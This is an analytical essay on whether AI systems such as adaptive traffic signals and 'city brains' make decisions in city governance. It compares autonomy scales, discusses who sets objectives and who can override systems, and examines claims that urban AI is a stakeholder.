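# Autonomous Urbanism: Whether AI Systems Could Become Decision-Makers in City Governance

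## What autonomous urbanism means and where the idea came from

Autonomous urbanism means running and planning a city partly with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make decisions, rather than only inform the people who make them. *Urban informatics, governmentality and the logics of urban control* (Kitchin, Coletta and McArdle, 2017) examines two Dublin systems that show the difference. On the Dublin Dashboard, a public website that opened in September 2014, officials could see where traffic was heavy and decide whether to act. In the city's traffic control room, a program called SCATS (the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System) used the same kind of data to change the traffic lights itself, while an operator watched and could override it.

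SCATS relies mainly on about 800 wire loops in the road that detect passing vehicles. The program uses the number of cars in a lane and the gaps between them to determine whether the last green light was too long or too short, then recalculates the next one. It also adjusts the timing to favour approaching buses. A full cycle of the lights can last from 40 to 130 seconds but rarely exceeds 80, because a longer wait is considered too much for people trying to cross. The program therefore decides the timing all day within limits that people set, and at least one of those limits reflects a judgement about how to weigh drivers' time against pedestrians'.

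### Who decides what in a city

A claim that an AI system makes a city's decisions needs to specify which decisions. Arrangements differ between countries, but most cities divide the work in roughly the same way. A council, usually elected, sets policy by passing local laws, approving the budget and choosing goals such as faster buses or fewer road deaths. Departments apply the resulting rules to individual cases, as when a planning officer refuses a building permit or a housing office ranks a family on a waiting list. Operators run the infrastructure from hour to hour, opening valves, dispatching repair crews and clearing traffic from junctions.

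Making policy and carrying it out overlap in city government. Many American cities appoint a professional manager to head the administration. In Morro Bay, California, the manager enforces municipal laws, directs daily operations and prepares the annual budget for elected officials to approve, according to the city's *City Manager* page. The person who carries out policy therefore also drafts much of what the council votes on.

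In Dublin, a national manual fixes the shortest and longest times for each traffic light phase. Engineers configure SCATS, the traffic control system, within those bounds, and operators adjust it when a road floods or a concert ends. If an operator tries to cut a red or green below the safety minimum, SCATS restores the original setting. The software overrides the operator in this case, but only to enforce a rule that other people wrote.

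A system that retimes a traffic light has taken over an operator's decision. A system that refused a permit would be taking over a department's decision, and one that settled whether the city favours buses over private cars would be taking over the council's. Evidence about traffic lights doesn't show whether AI could decide on permits or budgets. These kinds of decision overlap, however, because operating rules can contain policy. Kitchin and colleagues cite the surveillance scholar Torin Monahan's argument that traffic control rooms, though apparently neutral, favour driving over walking and private cars over public transport simply because they aim to maximise flow.

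### Smart city, urban AI and city brain

A smart city collects data through sensors and networks so that people can manage it with better information. The Conversation's *AI could make cities autonomous* describes smart cities similarly, as places that use such data to run services more smoothly. Researchers have long disagreed about what counts as a smart city. Urban AI is a narrower term for AI that senses, interprets and acts in a city, whether in a vehicle, a signal controller or software with no physical form.

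A city brain is a large platform that combines data from many city departments and uses AI to monitor, predict and sometimes control. Jian Wang, the engineer who founded Alibaba Cloud, writes in the preface to *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) that he helped launch the concept with the government of Hangzhou in 2016. *When AIs become oracles* (Cugurullo and Xu, 2025) reports that city brains now manage transport, safety, health and environmental monitoring in a growing number of cities, and that they have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Trinity College Dublin's summary of the study, *New research outlines pitfalls of posthuman, AI governance in real-world "city brain"*, adds that the models generate visions of a city's future for policymakers to use. Generating visions is closer to what a dashboard does than to what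 SCATS does. Both kinds of system are called city brains, so you can't tell from the name whether a given platform makes decisions.

### From cybernetics to dashboards

The hope of steering a city by feedback is far older than the smart city. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The field's central idea is the control loop, in which a controller senses the state of something, compares it with a desired state and acts to close the gap, as a thermostat does with a cold room. McQuire recounts in *The city without qualities* that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the field, described the city as primarily a communications centre for a 1950 magazine article on how to spread American cities out so that they might survive atomic attack.

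Jay Forrester used computers to turn the image into a method in *Urban Dynamics* (1969). He was an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with no background in urban affairs. His model divided a typical but imaginary American city into industry, housing and population, with nine variables for the city's condition and twenty-two for rates of change. Runs of the model tended to show that the anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s were futile. McQuire connects this result to the model's assumption that decay is a natural part of a city's evolution.

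New York went further and applied modelling to its city services. In 1969 the city and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had grown up on air-force contracts, founded a joint institute that modelled where to open fire stations and which ones to close. The main measure was response time. The data were poor, partly because some crews distrusted the project enough to compromise the recorded times. The model also ignored the fact that crews often came straight from another fire instead of from their station. It informed several rounds of closures between 1972 and 1976, while the number of fires climbed and engines increasingly came late or not at all. People still dispute how much of the destruction in the Bronx and elsewhere can be blamed on the model.

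Unions objected that the closures singled out Black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods, but two courts disagreed. One judge held that the choice of which fire companies to close was "premised solely upon the neutral, nonracial, scientific, and empirical data available". The computer had no authority to close anything, and city officials made the decision. Yet the judge attributed the decision to the data, which made it hard to contest as a choice officials had made.

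At about the same time, E. S. Savas asked in the journal *Science* how well the control loop fitted New York's government. The planning scholar Rob Goodspeed sets out the difficulties in *‘Cybernetics in City Hall’ and the Challenge of Real-Time Urban Management*, a post on the blog Goodspeed Update. Elections push mayors towards small, visible acts, and bureaucracies are slow to carry out decisions. Above all, a control loop needs a target, as a thermostat needs a set temperature, and a city may be unable to agree on one. Goodspeed later argued, in a paper whose abstract The Living Library reproduces, that the smart city promoted by corporations, with its real-time monitoring and control, is equivalent to the urban cybernetics of the 1970s.

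From the 1990s on, city halls mostly adopted the sensing half of the loop and left it to people to act on the data. Places Journal's *Mission Control*, a history of the urban dashboard, traces these systems from CompStat, the New York police's 1994 system of crime maps and statistics, to Baltimore's CitiStat in 1999, where department heads stood before a wall of screens to account for their units' figures. Rio de Janeiro's operations centre, the grandest version, drew live data from 32 agencies and 12 private concessions, such as bus and electricity companies, and employed about 400 people in three shifts to watch and process them.

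*Adaptive Cities* (Gershenson, Santi and Ratti, 2016) brought acting on the city back into the idea. It divided the urban control loop into information, algorithms and agents, with an agent being anything that acts on the city. People had traditionally filled all three roles, it observed, but machines now assisted or replaced them. Gershenson and his colleagues argued for more automation because the parts of a city constantly affect one another, so its problems change while planners are solving them and the best solutions become outdated. A controller must therefore adapt as fast as the city does. They imagined a system that knew where every person and vehicle was heading and found the best route for each, but conceded that cities lack the information. They also asked how much of a city could be automated in this way. Such a system would also face the difficulty Savas raised, since finding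 the best route for everybody requires some agreement about whose journey comes first.

### Cugurullo's autonomous city

Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, gave the idea its current form. *Urban Artificial Intelligence* (Cugurullo, 2020) defines urban AIs as artefacts operating in cities that can acquire and make sense of information about their surroundings. They can use this information to act rationally, according to pre-defined goals, even when some of it is missing, and they decide without supervision. "Rationally" here means that the system tries for the best result by a measure somebody fixed beforehand. The definition therefore requires independence in choosing actions but not in choosing goals.

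Cugurullo named three main kinds of urban AI (self-driving cars, robots and city brains) and added software agents that have no body, such as a program that decides who deserves a mortgage. In an autonomous city, such systems increasingly take over roles that people used to fill, until the city can operate without human input. "Autonomous urbanism" and "autonomous city" also have other meanings. *Blueprint for Autonomous Urbanism* (2017), from NACTO, the American association of city transportation officials, is about planning streets for self-driving vehicles, and some scholars use "autonomous city" for a municipality that is politically and economically independent.

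A strict reading of Cugurullo's definition excludes Dublin's traffic lights, because an operator supervises them. In *Autonomous cities and AI*, a guide for a United Nations initiative on smart cities, Geray (2026) defines an autonomous city more broadly, as one whose systems are autonomous to varying extents while human government stays in place throughout. The guide's standard example is adaptive traffic management. Whether autonomous cities already exist therefore depends a good deal on the definition, though Geray calls even the broader concept "largely exploratory".

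Cugurullo's boldest claim was that AIs were entering urban governance and planning, "thus becoming decision and policy makers". Later writers have since called urban AI an active stakeholder in the city. The support for Cugurullo's claim is thin, as the paper cites only one work for it, by Zhang and others (2019). On the spread of city brains from traffic into planning, health, safety and governance, Cugurullo relies on a forecast by Alibaba, the company behind the best-known city brain. Cugurullo acknowledged the gap, and listed the decisions that a city brain has the power to make among the topics that still needed research. Three years later, *The governance of artificial intelligence in the "autonomous city"*, an editorial by Cugurullo, Barns, Del Casino and colleagues (2023), argued that AI was unsettling the smart-city model, which had always assumed human policymakers at its core.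 But it allowed that completely autonomous cities "might be far away in the future".

### The Masdar City case

The paper's fieldwork was about transport. Cugurullo compared two driverless vehicles in Masdar City to distinguish automation from autonomy. Masdar City is a planned settlement in Abu Dhabi that the emirate's ruler launched in 2007 as a testbed for new urban technology, at a projected cost of 20 billion US dollars.

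The older one, the Personal Rapid Transit or PRT, dates from 2009. Its small cars run beneath the city on a walled level that pedestrians cannot enter. A passenger picks a station on a touchscreen, and the car follows a line of sensors in the floor at up to 40 kilometres an hour, unable to detect anything else. When Cugurullo asked a manager what would happen if somebody walked in front of a car, the manager said it would run the person over. The planners had dealt with uncertainty by designing surroundings in which nothing unexpected should get in a car's way.

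About ten years later the Masdar Initiative, the public company in charge, began running the Navya Autonom, a driverless shuttle, on open streets. The shuttle detects obstacles with two cameras and two lidar units, which measure distance with laser light. According to Cugurullo, it works out its own route as it goes. Unlike the PRT, which repeats what its engineers decided in advance, the Autonom has to respond to changing conditions on the street.

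The evidence comes from planning documents and ten months of field research in Abu Dhabi. Cugurullo held 20 semi-structured and 18 unstructured interviews in 2011 with people from the main state and private bodies in the project, and five more online in 2019. These sources are good for learning how the PRT worked and what the project's insiders wanted from it, but much weaker on the shuttle. Thirty-eight of the 43 interviews took place years before the shuttle arrived, and Cugurullo cites the manufacturer for its abilities. Other researchers cannot check the transcripts, which remain closed to protect people who spoke under an authoritarian government.

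The case also does not support the claim about governance. The shuttle took over a driver's work, but it was the Masdar Initiative that decided to stop extending the PRT, which now serves about a tenth of the city, and to pave roads for autonomous cars instead. The Initiative earns a share of the revenue when a product it has tested goes on sale, so it had a commercial reason to back whatever was in demand. Cugurullo concluded that the new technology served to preserve the ruling family's power.

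### Three separate questions

Writing on autonomous cities tends to conflate three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a system can decide, which depends on definitions and engineering. A shuttle that picks its own way through traffic is relevant here. The second is whether systems already decide things for cities. Answering it requires evidence of what triggered a particular action, whether that action belonged to an operator, a department or the council, and who could have stopped it. A supplier's plans for next year are not evidence of this. The third is whether systems should decide, which is a question for law and political argument and would remain open even if every city had already handed its decisions over. In The Conversation, Cugurullo calls close monitoring of the field vital and also asks whether AI should be so closely involved in running cities at all.

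## Where decision support ends and decision-making begins

Making a decision takes several steps, and a city can give some of them to a machine while people keep the rest. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales for this kind of sharing to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote control of undersea equipment. A single scale can't describe a machine that does one part of a job alone and leaves another part entirely to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. One system can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

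For a city it helps to add the source of the goal and what happens afterwards, and to separate listing the options from choosing among them. That makes seven steps. In a road repair programme they look like this:

1. Sensing: a survey van films the road surface.
2. Interpreting: an engineer or a program judges how deep a crack goes.
3. Setting the objective: somebody settles whether the programme should keep the busiest roads smooth or bring every district up to the same standard.
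4. Listing options: the crew could patch the road, resurface it, rebuild it or leave it for a year.
5. Choosing: somebody or something picks one option for this road.
6. Executing: a work order goes out and the crew starts digging.
7. Reviewing: somebody checks whether the repair lasted and hears from the streets that got none.

The order is not strict, and the objective often comes first because it determines what is worth sensing. For example, a city that cares about cyclists will film the cycle lanes.

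The Dublin Dashboard senses traffic and does a little of the interpreting, while officials handle every other step. SCATS, the program that runs Dublin's traffic lights, senses, interprets, chooses and executes. Engineers and a national manual set its objective and limit its options, and an operator reviews the results as they happen. A planning department could divide the work another way, with software generating fifty layouts for a street and planners making all the choices.

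A system that handles only the early steps of a decision can still do harm. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, by what they are permitted to do rather than what they are able to do. It places decision support at the second of five levels and notes that advice "can indirectly degrade human decisions".

### Who may put a choice into effect

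Geray wrote the guide to autonomous cities for the UN initiative United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC). The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published it in July 2026. The guide grades systems by how closely people control them. Its appendix numbers the levels from 1 to 4 and uses 0 for a capability the system lacks.

| Level | Name | What the system may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
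| 1 | Human in the loop | Advise, recommend or process data, with no authority to execute | Review the output, make the final decision and start the action |
| 2 | Human on the loop | Make and carry out operational decisions within tightly defined parameters | Monitor continuously, so that they can intervene |
| 3 | Human in command | Carry out individual actions with no person in the loop | Set the rules, the constraints and the overall objectives |
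| 4 | Human out of the loop | Perceive, formulate "policy or operational decisions" and execute them | Nothing during operation, when they cannot even override the system |

The largest change comes between levels 1 and 2, where the system gains execution authority, meaning permission to carry out its choices without a person approving them first. At level 1, Geray places liability entirely on the human operator. At level 2, much depends on speed, because an operator who sees a problem too late cannot prevent it.

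A system can move from level 2 to level 3 without any change to its software. SCATS is at level 2 while an operator watches it, but would be at level 3 if the control room were empty. The level describes an arrangement between people and software, so a city can change it by changing a staff rota.

Level 4 would include systems as different as one that writes transport policy and a park sprinkler that nobody can override, since the sprinkler makes operational decisions. Geray also holds that a city cannot fully delegate decision-making authority to automated systems, so it is hard to see when a city could properly use level 4 for policy.

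Having a person approve every decision would be impractical. Dublin's traffic lights rarely take more than 80 seconds to complete a cycle, so a typical junction completes at least 45 cycles an hour. An operator overseeing a hundred junctions would have to approve at least 4,500 cycles an hour, while a yearly list of roads to repair needs only one vote. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets autonomy separately for each class of task, at the point where the expected harm balances the cost of human review. It defines six levels of autonomy by the rights a system exercises "without a human at the moment of action". Systems at every level may access data and draw inferences from it. They gain the right to use tools at level three, to act at level four and to delegate at level five.

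Rashid Mushkani, a researcher in Montreal, has proposed tiers specifically for cities. Mushkani (2025), in *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities*, wrote them for prospective artificial general intelligence, which would coordinate many areas of city government at once. They run as follows:

- Tier 0, tool: people design and execute, and the AI supplies performance metrics.
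- Tier 1, assistant: the AI proposes options and a person selects one.
- Tier 2, associate: the AI executes routine tasks and a person intervenes on exceptions.
- Tier 3, pioneer: the AI explores novel policies and people review strategic outcomes.

Mushkani takes the tier names from Zhang and others (2025), who wrote about an autonomous scientist. Mushkani advises cities to start at the low tiers and move up only as the public accepts wider powers for the system and as cities calibrate an "Urban Reasonableness Layer", a proposed check on whether the system's choices meet a community's standard of what is reasonable.

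The lower tiers match Geray's levels fairly well. An assistant has a human in the loop. An associate falls between levels 2 and 3, because a person who steps in on exceptions need not be watching all the time. The pioneer tier has no counterpart, because it is defined by what the system decides about and doesn't specify whether the system may act. The phrase "review strategic outcomes" suggests that people review a new policy after it takes effect. But elsewhere Mushkani describes the top of the range as systems that propose novel policies, subject to human review. On that reading, a council votes before a policy takes effect, so Mushkani's highest tier falls under Geray's lowest level.

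The names for these roles do not have consistent meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale by Morris and others in which an AI "consultant" takes a substantial part in the work, but only when a person calls on it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts a scale by Feng and others in which the consultant is the human user, and the AI leads the work and asks for the user's expertise. A supplier who offers a city a "consultant-level" system could mean either.

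### Who sets the goal

Alok Tiwari, a planning scholar in Jeddah, draws the line at a different step. *Beyond Automation* (Tiwari, 2025) distinguishes automation, autonomy and agency, chiefly by where a system's goals come from. An automated system follows fixed rules and sets no goals. An autonomous system adapts its behaviour to changing conditions to pursue goals that people have defined. Tiwari calls this instrumental autonomy, meaning that the system can work out how best to do a task but cannot choose the task. A system with agency sets and modifies its own goals. For example, it might decide on its own that preparing for climate change has become more important than keeping traffic moving.

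Tiwari's typology also pairs automation with constant supervision, autonomy with periodic supervision and agency with minimal supervision. But a system's type need not determine how much supervision it gets. A fixed-time traffic signal can run unsupervised for months, and a city could supervise a goal-setting system more closely than any other.

Standards bodies disagree about what "autonomous" means. According to bidt's *autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German institute for digital research, the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 reserves the term for a system that can change its own goal or intended use without outside intervention, control or oversight. That is close to what Tiwari calls agency. BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines autonomy in aviation as a scale of human oversight and control, without mentioning goals. An adaptive traffic signal is thus autonomous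 for Geray and Tiwari, autonomous to some degree by the British definition, and not autonomous by the international one. A city that buys an "autonomous" system needs to know which definition the contract uses.

The disagreement over terms reflects a deeper one about whether a system becomes a decision-maker when it chooses the means to a goal or only when it chooses the goal itself. The argument for the second view is that a program that minimises average delay serves whoever chose that target. If choosing means were enough, a thermostat would also be a decision-maker, and the term would be too broad to be of much use.

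Most officials choose only the means to goals that others set. A planning officer applies a code that other people wrote, but refusing a permit is plainly a decision. If only setting goals counted as decision-making, almost nobody in a city hall below the council would decide anything.

Means and ends are also hard to separate. Shorter journeys are the end for a signal program, but the council may want them as a means to a livelier city centre. A loosely worded goal makes the separation harder, because somebody has to turn it into a measure. Suppose a council asks for less waiting at a junction that 900 drivers and 100 pedestrians use each hour. Under one plan, each driver waits 20 seconds and each pedestrian 90. Under another, each driver waits 30 seconds and each pedestrian 40. The average wait is 27 seconds under the first plan and 31 under the second, so a program that minimises the average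 will pick the first, while one that minimises the longest wait will pick the second. Whoever turned "less waiting" into a formula chose between drivers and pedestrians. If a system picked the measure itself, it would be setting an objective, even if the choice looked like a technical detail.

A system is therefore making decisions if it chooses how to pursue a goal and is allowed to act on that choice. If it also chooses the goal, its decisions reach higher in the city's hierarchy.

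### The claim that city platforms already show agency

Tiwari argues that two existing platforms show early signs of agency: City Brain, the Alibaba platform that began in Hangzhou, and the CityMind AI Agent, which answers residents' questions and handles routine administrative tasks for several municipalities. The main evidence on City Brain is that it reroutes traffic to let emergency vehicles through, which Tiwari presents as weighing competing priorities in real time.

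A system can weigh priorities without setting them. For example, a traffic program might give each plan a penalty, P = d + 20e, and pick the plan with the lowest one. Here d is the total delay to ordinary vehicles and e is the delay to any ambulance, both in minutes. An official chose the weight of 20, deciding that a minute of ambulance delay matters as much as twenty minutes of ordinary delay. When there is no ambulance, e is zero and the program minimizes ordinary delay. If an ambulance appears, leaving the lights alone might cause 100 minutes of ordinary delay and hold the ambulance up for 3, a penalty of 160. If clearing a path would cause 130 minutes of ordinary delay and hold the ambulance up for half a minute, the penalty would be 140, so the program would clear the path.

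To someone watching the street, the system appears to have changed its priorities from cars to ambulances, but the value of 20 that the official set has not changed. Agency in Tiwari's sense would require the program to change that value. If it cut the value to 5, the penalties would be 115 and 132.5, and the ambulance would wait.

Tiwari concedes most of this, granting that people define City Brain's goals, that both platforms stay within parameters people specify, and that CityMind still mainly communicates and retrieves information. Tiwari even gives City Brain earlier as an example of autonomy, the middle category. Tiwari calls the platforms' agency "emergent" and warns against confusing adaptive autonomy with full strategic independence. But the typology classifies systems by who sets their goals, and by that criterion neither platform has moved beyond autonomy, so "emergent" is a prediction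 about what they may become.

The evidence is also weak because the paper is conceptual and reports no new data. Judging by their titles, the two works it cites for the emergency rerouting are about simulated daily life in a virtual smart home and managing the quality of software agents in smart cities. It cites a paper on a "search-and-destroy agent" for how CityMind copes with system failures. Tiwari does identify the research that would settle the matter, which is long-term studies that look for moments when a system re-prioritises tasks or values without direct human instruction. In the ambulance example, the evidence would be a log showing that the 20 had changed without a person changing it.

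### Four cases

Four systems show how much the schemes differ. A fixed-time signal changes on a schedule. An adaptive signal adjusts its own timing while an operator watches. A ranking program lists roads in order of their need for repair. The last system shifts a city's budget between goals, such as drainage and road resurfacing, and appears twice in the table because it matters a great deal whether the system can move the money itself. Geray and Tiwari themselves classify both kinds of signal. Mushkani places an AI traffic system in Shanghai at an intermediate level of autonomy; that system reportedly cut peak congestion by about 15 per cent. The other entries apply their definitions.

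| Case | Geray | Tiwari | Mushkani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time signal | Automated, not autonomous | Automation | No clear tier |
| Adaptive signal with an operator watching | Level 2 | Autonomy | Associate |
| Ranking of roads for repair | Level 1 | Automation or autonomy, depending on the method | Assistant |
| Budget system that moves money by its own priorities, with no override | Level 4 | Agency | Pioneer |
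| Budget system that can only propose a new priority | Level 1 | Unclear | Pioneer |

The schemes largely agree on how to classify the adaptive signal, which may be why writers on autonomous cities use it so often. Execution authority is a sign of machine decision-making only where the machine also chooses, as the fixed-time signal shows. Nobody approves each change of its lights, so on execution alone it resembles Geray's level 3, but an engineer made every choice in advance.

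Tiwari's typology fits the road ranking poorly because it has no place for execution. It classes a list produced by a fixed formula as automation and a list from a model that learns from new surveys as autonomy, though neither program can carry out repairs. On Geray's scale, how people use the list matters more. Suppose it covers 300 streets and the city can afford to repair 40. If engineers review the list and argue for changes, it is a recommendation at level 1. If the works department funds the top 40 every year without the active review that level 1 requires, the program still lacks the execution authority required for level 2. The guide has no level for a recommendation that people approve without looking, even though real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, may already have moved to the program.

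Even the budget system can't be classified without more detail. A council might adopt a rule that moves up to two million euros from resurfacing to drainage whenever forecast rainfall passes a set amount. The program would shift money between goals, but the council would have fixed the trade-off, so in Tiwari's terms this would be autonomy. It would become agency if the program altered the rule. The classifications differ most for the version that can only propose a new priority. It fits both Mushkani's highest tier and Geray's lowest level, because Mushkani looks at how novel the policy is and Geray at who puts it into effect.

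### One score for a whole city

Geray also suggests combining the levels into an autonomy score for the whole city, as a plain or weighted average of the scores of its systems. The guide gives no worked example, but suppose a city runs its water supply and traffic signals at level 4 and its building permits and housing waiting list at level 1. Its plain average is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 2.5. A second city that leaves permits and housing to software that nobody can override, but keeps people in the loop for water and traffic, also scores 2.5. So does a third city with two systems at level 2 and two at level 3, although it has none at level 4.

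Weights can make the comparison worse. Geray suggests that a city might give more weight to systems whose failure would have broad consequences, such as energy, mobility, public safety and water, and less to lower-risk administrative systems. Suppose water and traffic count three times, while permits and housing count once because the city treats them as administration. The first city now scores 3.25 and the second 1.75. The second city, where software alone determines who gets a home, appears much less autonomous than the first. A careful city would not rate housing as low-risk, but the score depends on that judgement, and a reader who saw only the total could not tell how the city had made it.

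An average also treats the gaps between levels as equal. But going from 1 to 2 gives a system the power to act, while going from 2 to 3 may only mean that the operator is no longer present.

Scoring a single system raises the same difficulty. The guide has nine questions, four about perceiving the environment, three about decision-making and two about learning. Two of the decision-making questions helpfully separate ends from means, covering whether the system adapts its own objectives and whether it makes choices to achieve them. The guide doesn't explain how to combine the nine answers into one score, and a plain average could rate a system that only advises more than twice as high as one that decides. A survey platform that films, interprets and learns with no human involvement but only recommends repairs could get 4 on the six questions about perceiving and learning, 1 on each of two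 about decision-making and 0 for adapting its objectives, an average of about 2.9. A program that reads one application form, judges whether the project complies and sends out the refusal itself, with no possibility of override, would average about 1.3 if it got 4 for gathering information, interpreting it and choosing, and 0 for everything else.

Geray warns that a city can have a relatively high average and still govern a critical area badly, and that a high score is not automatically desirable. The guide calls for risk profiles and written findings to accompany any total. A second form covers twenty general factors, such as lawfulness, accountability and how well people can intervene. These safeguards are useful, but they mean the information a resident would want is in the separate entries. In November 2026 the ITU published a separate report, *Good practices for city AI agents*, which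 uses four tiers of risk.

### A working test

Three questions show where a system sits between decision support and decision-making more precisely than a level of automation does: who sets the objective, who can carry out the decision, and who can in practice refuse it. They apply to any system that makes a choice, which excludes traffic signals that run on fixed timings.

A city can find out who sets a system's objective by checking who can change the target or weights in its settings. If the supplier shipped a default target that nobody at the city examined, the supplier set the objective. The check also helps show who should be making the decision. For example, the council should decide how to balance buses against private cars, even if that target sits in a signal engineer's configuration file.

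A system has execution authority if its outputs take effect when nobody does anything, such as when traffic lights change, a refusal letter goes out or money moves. A system whose recommendations have no effect until someone acts on them is formally decision support.

People can use a legal right to refuse a decision only if they know it has been made, understand it well enough to object, and have time to stop it before it takes effect. How much time they need depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *Separating Capability from Permission* contrasts an agent that changes code in a repository, where people can restore the earlier version, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process, where they can't. In a city, a badly timed green light lasts only a minute or two, but a family wrongly removed from a housing list may lose a home to someone else before anyone hears their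 appeal.

A system becomes a decision-maker when its choices take effect unless a person steps in. A system without the authority to carry out its choices can also be a decision-maker in practice, if the people who must approve those choices are unable to refuse them. Neither kind of system has to set the objective, but one that does has taken over far more of the city's business.

In Dublin, people set the objective, SCATS executes, and the operator can usually refuse. SCATS therefore makes the kind of decisions an operator makes. Only officials could act on New York's fire-station model, so it was decision support as long as they were free to reject its results. With the road ranking, people also set the objective and only people can execute. Whether the ranking is decision support then depends on whether an engineer who thinks the street ranked 41st needs repair more than the one ranked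 12th could actually get the two swapped.

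## Whether an AI system can be an active stakeholder in a city

A program that retimes traffic lights makes decisions that an operator would otherwise make. It can do this without anything comparable to the operator's salary, opinions or commute. *The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities* (Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless describes urban AI as "an active stakeholder which makes decisions and shapes urban governance". The article is a critical commentary that argues from published work and reports no new fieldwork.

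### How AI urbanism differs from smart urbanism

Cugurullo and colleagues use "smart urbanism" to mean the planning and management practices behind the smart city, and "AI urbanism" to mean practices that AI influences. They compare the two in nine categories and stress that smart urbanism and AI urbanism are different but not opposites.

| Category | Smart urbanism | AI urbanism |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Networked sensors in objects and buildings | Objects that can act as well as sense |
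| Action | Counting, such as the number of subway passengers | Producing accounts of why and how things happen |
| Space | Often confined or hidden places, such as underground tracks | Streets, shops and homes, among people |
| Agency | Automation, which repeats a programmed action | Autonomy, the capacity to decide independently |
| Culture | A term that few people understood | Familiar from films, games and phones |
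| Personality | None | Names, voices and nicknames that suggest a character |
| Governance | A tool that informs policymakers | An active stakeholder that makes decisions |
| Time | The present | The future, through prediction |
| Materiality | Small, light devices | Vehicles and robots that take up space, and software whose decisions lead to new buildings |

An account here means a basic narrative. The commentary's example is software from the American company Palantir, which analyses urban data to explain who will commit a crime, how and where. A subway counter only produces a number, and staff have to work out what it means.

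People in Milton Keynes, England, pat delivery robots as if they were dogs, and users often attribute a personality to a complex device because that is the easiest way to explain its behaviour. Cugurullo and colleagues hold that these machines have no personality beyond what people project onto them. People could be projecting in the same way when they see an AI system as having a stake in a city.

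In the governance category, the commentary compares a dashboard, which displays information, with a city brain, which controls systems. The two need not belong to different eras. Dublin had a dashboard and SCATS, its traffic control system, at the same time. Engineers in Sydney developed SCATS in the 1970s, so cities were letting machines control traffic well before the term "smart city" appeared, which the commentary dates to the late 1990s.

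### The steps of the argument

The case for calling urban AI a stakeholder has five steps:

1. A dashboard brings together information for city managers. It influences their decisions but makes none.
2. Urban AIs can make decisions independently. A driverless car chooses its route, whereas an automated train cannot leave its track.
3. Some urban AIs use this capacity in governance. City brains manage traffic and determine mobility strategies "independent of humans", and predictive policing programs pick out people they classify as suspicious.
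4. Anything that makes decisions in governance is a participant in it and more than a tool.
5. Urban AI is therefore an active stakeholder.

Cugurullo and colleagues don't state the fourth step separately, but their conclusion depends on it. City brains are better evidence for the third step than policing is. In an earlier passage, they explain that police officers interpret the software's accounts, expand on them and then act. The software therefore lacks execution authority, and it is decision support as long as officers are free to disregard it.

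The commentary also qualifies the claim by noting that urban AIs are not conscious and can produce a detailed text without grasping its meaning. They learn from records of what people did before, so their decisions may be conservative even if the act of deciding is new. If a city trains a program on twenty years of paving decisions that favoured wealthy districts, the program may choose streets that no official has considered, but they will probably be in the same districts because it learned the officials' preference.

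Cugurullo and colleagues describe urban AI in general as a stakeholder. Near the end of their commentary, they ask which urban AIs can count as stakeholders and how anybody could identify "their stakes and logics", but leave both questions open. This order is odd, because having a stake is normally what makes someone a stakeholder.

### Two tests from management theory

R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) gives the usual definition of a stakeholder in an organisation, which is any group or individual "who can affect or is affected by the achievement of the organization's objectives".

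An adaptive traffic signal affects whether a city meets its target for bus times, so it meets the "can affect" half of Freeman's definition of a stakeholder if a program counts as an individual. But if "individual" covers a program, it is hard to exclude a heatwave that buckles the tram rails. Freeman made the definition broad on purpose, because managers need to know about anyone who can upset their plans, and he accepted that some companies have to count terrorist groups as stakeholders. Managers can bargain with such parties, resist them or try to win them over, whereas they deal with a signal program by changing its settings.

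The second half of the definition covers those whom the organisation affects. A council can change a signal program by resetting it or switching it off, but being changed is not enough to make something a stakeholder, since a council also changes a bridge by repainting it. A resident who loses a bus route is worse off, and nobody has shown that a signal program can be made worse off.

Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a more demanding test in 1997, based on three attributes, to explain which stakeholders managers pay attention to. A party has power if it can impose its will on the other party, and legitimacy if people generally see its conduct as proper by society's norms. Its claim is more urgent the more it would suffer from delay and the more it matters to that party. A party with all three attributes is a "definitive" stakeholder and gets the most attention.

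Suppose a city brain holds a light green for an ambulance. It makes forty drivers wait, the council has authorised it to do so, and the need is urgent. On a loose reading, the system has all three attributes of power, legitimacy and urgency. A wheelchair user who can't cross the same junction in time has a legitimate and urgent claim but little power, and so is only a "dependent" stakeholder. On this reading, the control system ranks above a resident it is supposed to serve.

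On a strict reading, none of the attributes belongs to the system. The power carries out the council's will, the legitimacy comes from the council's authorisation, and the urgent claim is the patient's. The system has no claim of its own, so it isn't a stakeholder.

Some management scholars would rather widen stakeholder theory. *Actor‐networking stakeholder theory for today's corporate communications* (2010) proposes including non-human influences, arguing that company crises result partly from influences the companies had failed to acknowledge. In corporate governance, *Is Artificial Intelligence a New Stakeholding Agent?* (2025) makes a claim much like the one about cities, that AI has developed from a passive tool into an autonomous entity, but concedes that it "does not have intent like a human". The paper's published version adds that AI reduces delay in governance by 55.3 per cent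 compared with conventional arrangements. Such a figure is evidence that AI affects a company, but not that it has a stake in one.

### Effects, agency, interests and responsibility

Someone who calls a system a stakeholder may mean that it has effects, is an agent, has interests or bears responsibility. Adults often have all four properties, but an entity can have some without the others.

| | Has effects | Is an agent | Has interests | Can bear moral responsibility |
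|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave | Yes | No | No | No |
| Newborn child | Yes | Barely | Yes | No |
| Search-and-rescue dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adaptive signal program | Yes | On some definitions | No sign of any | No |
| Traffic engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

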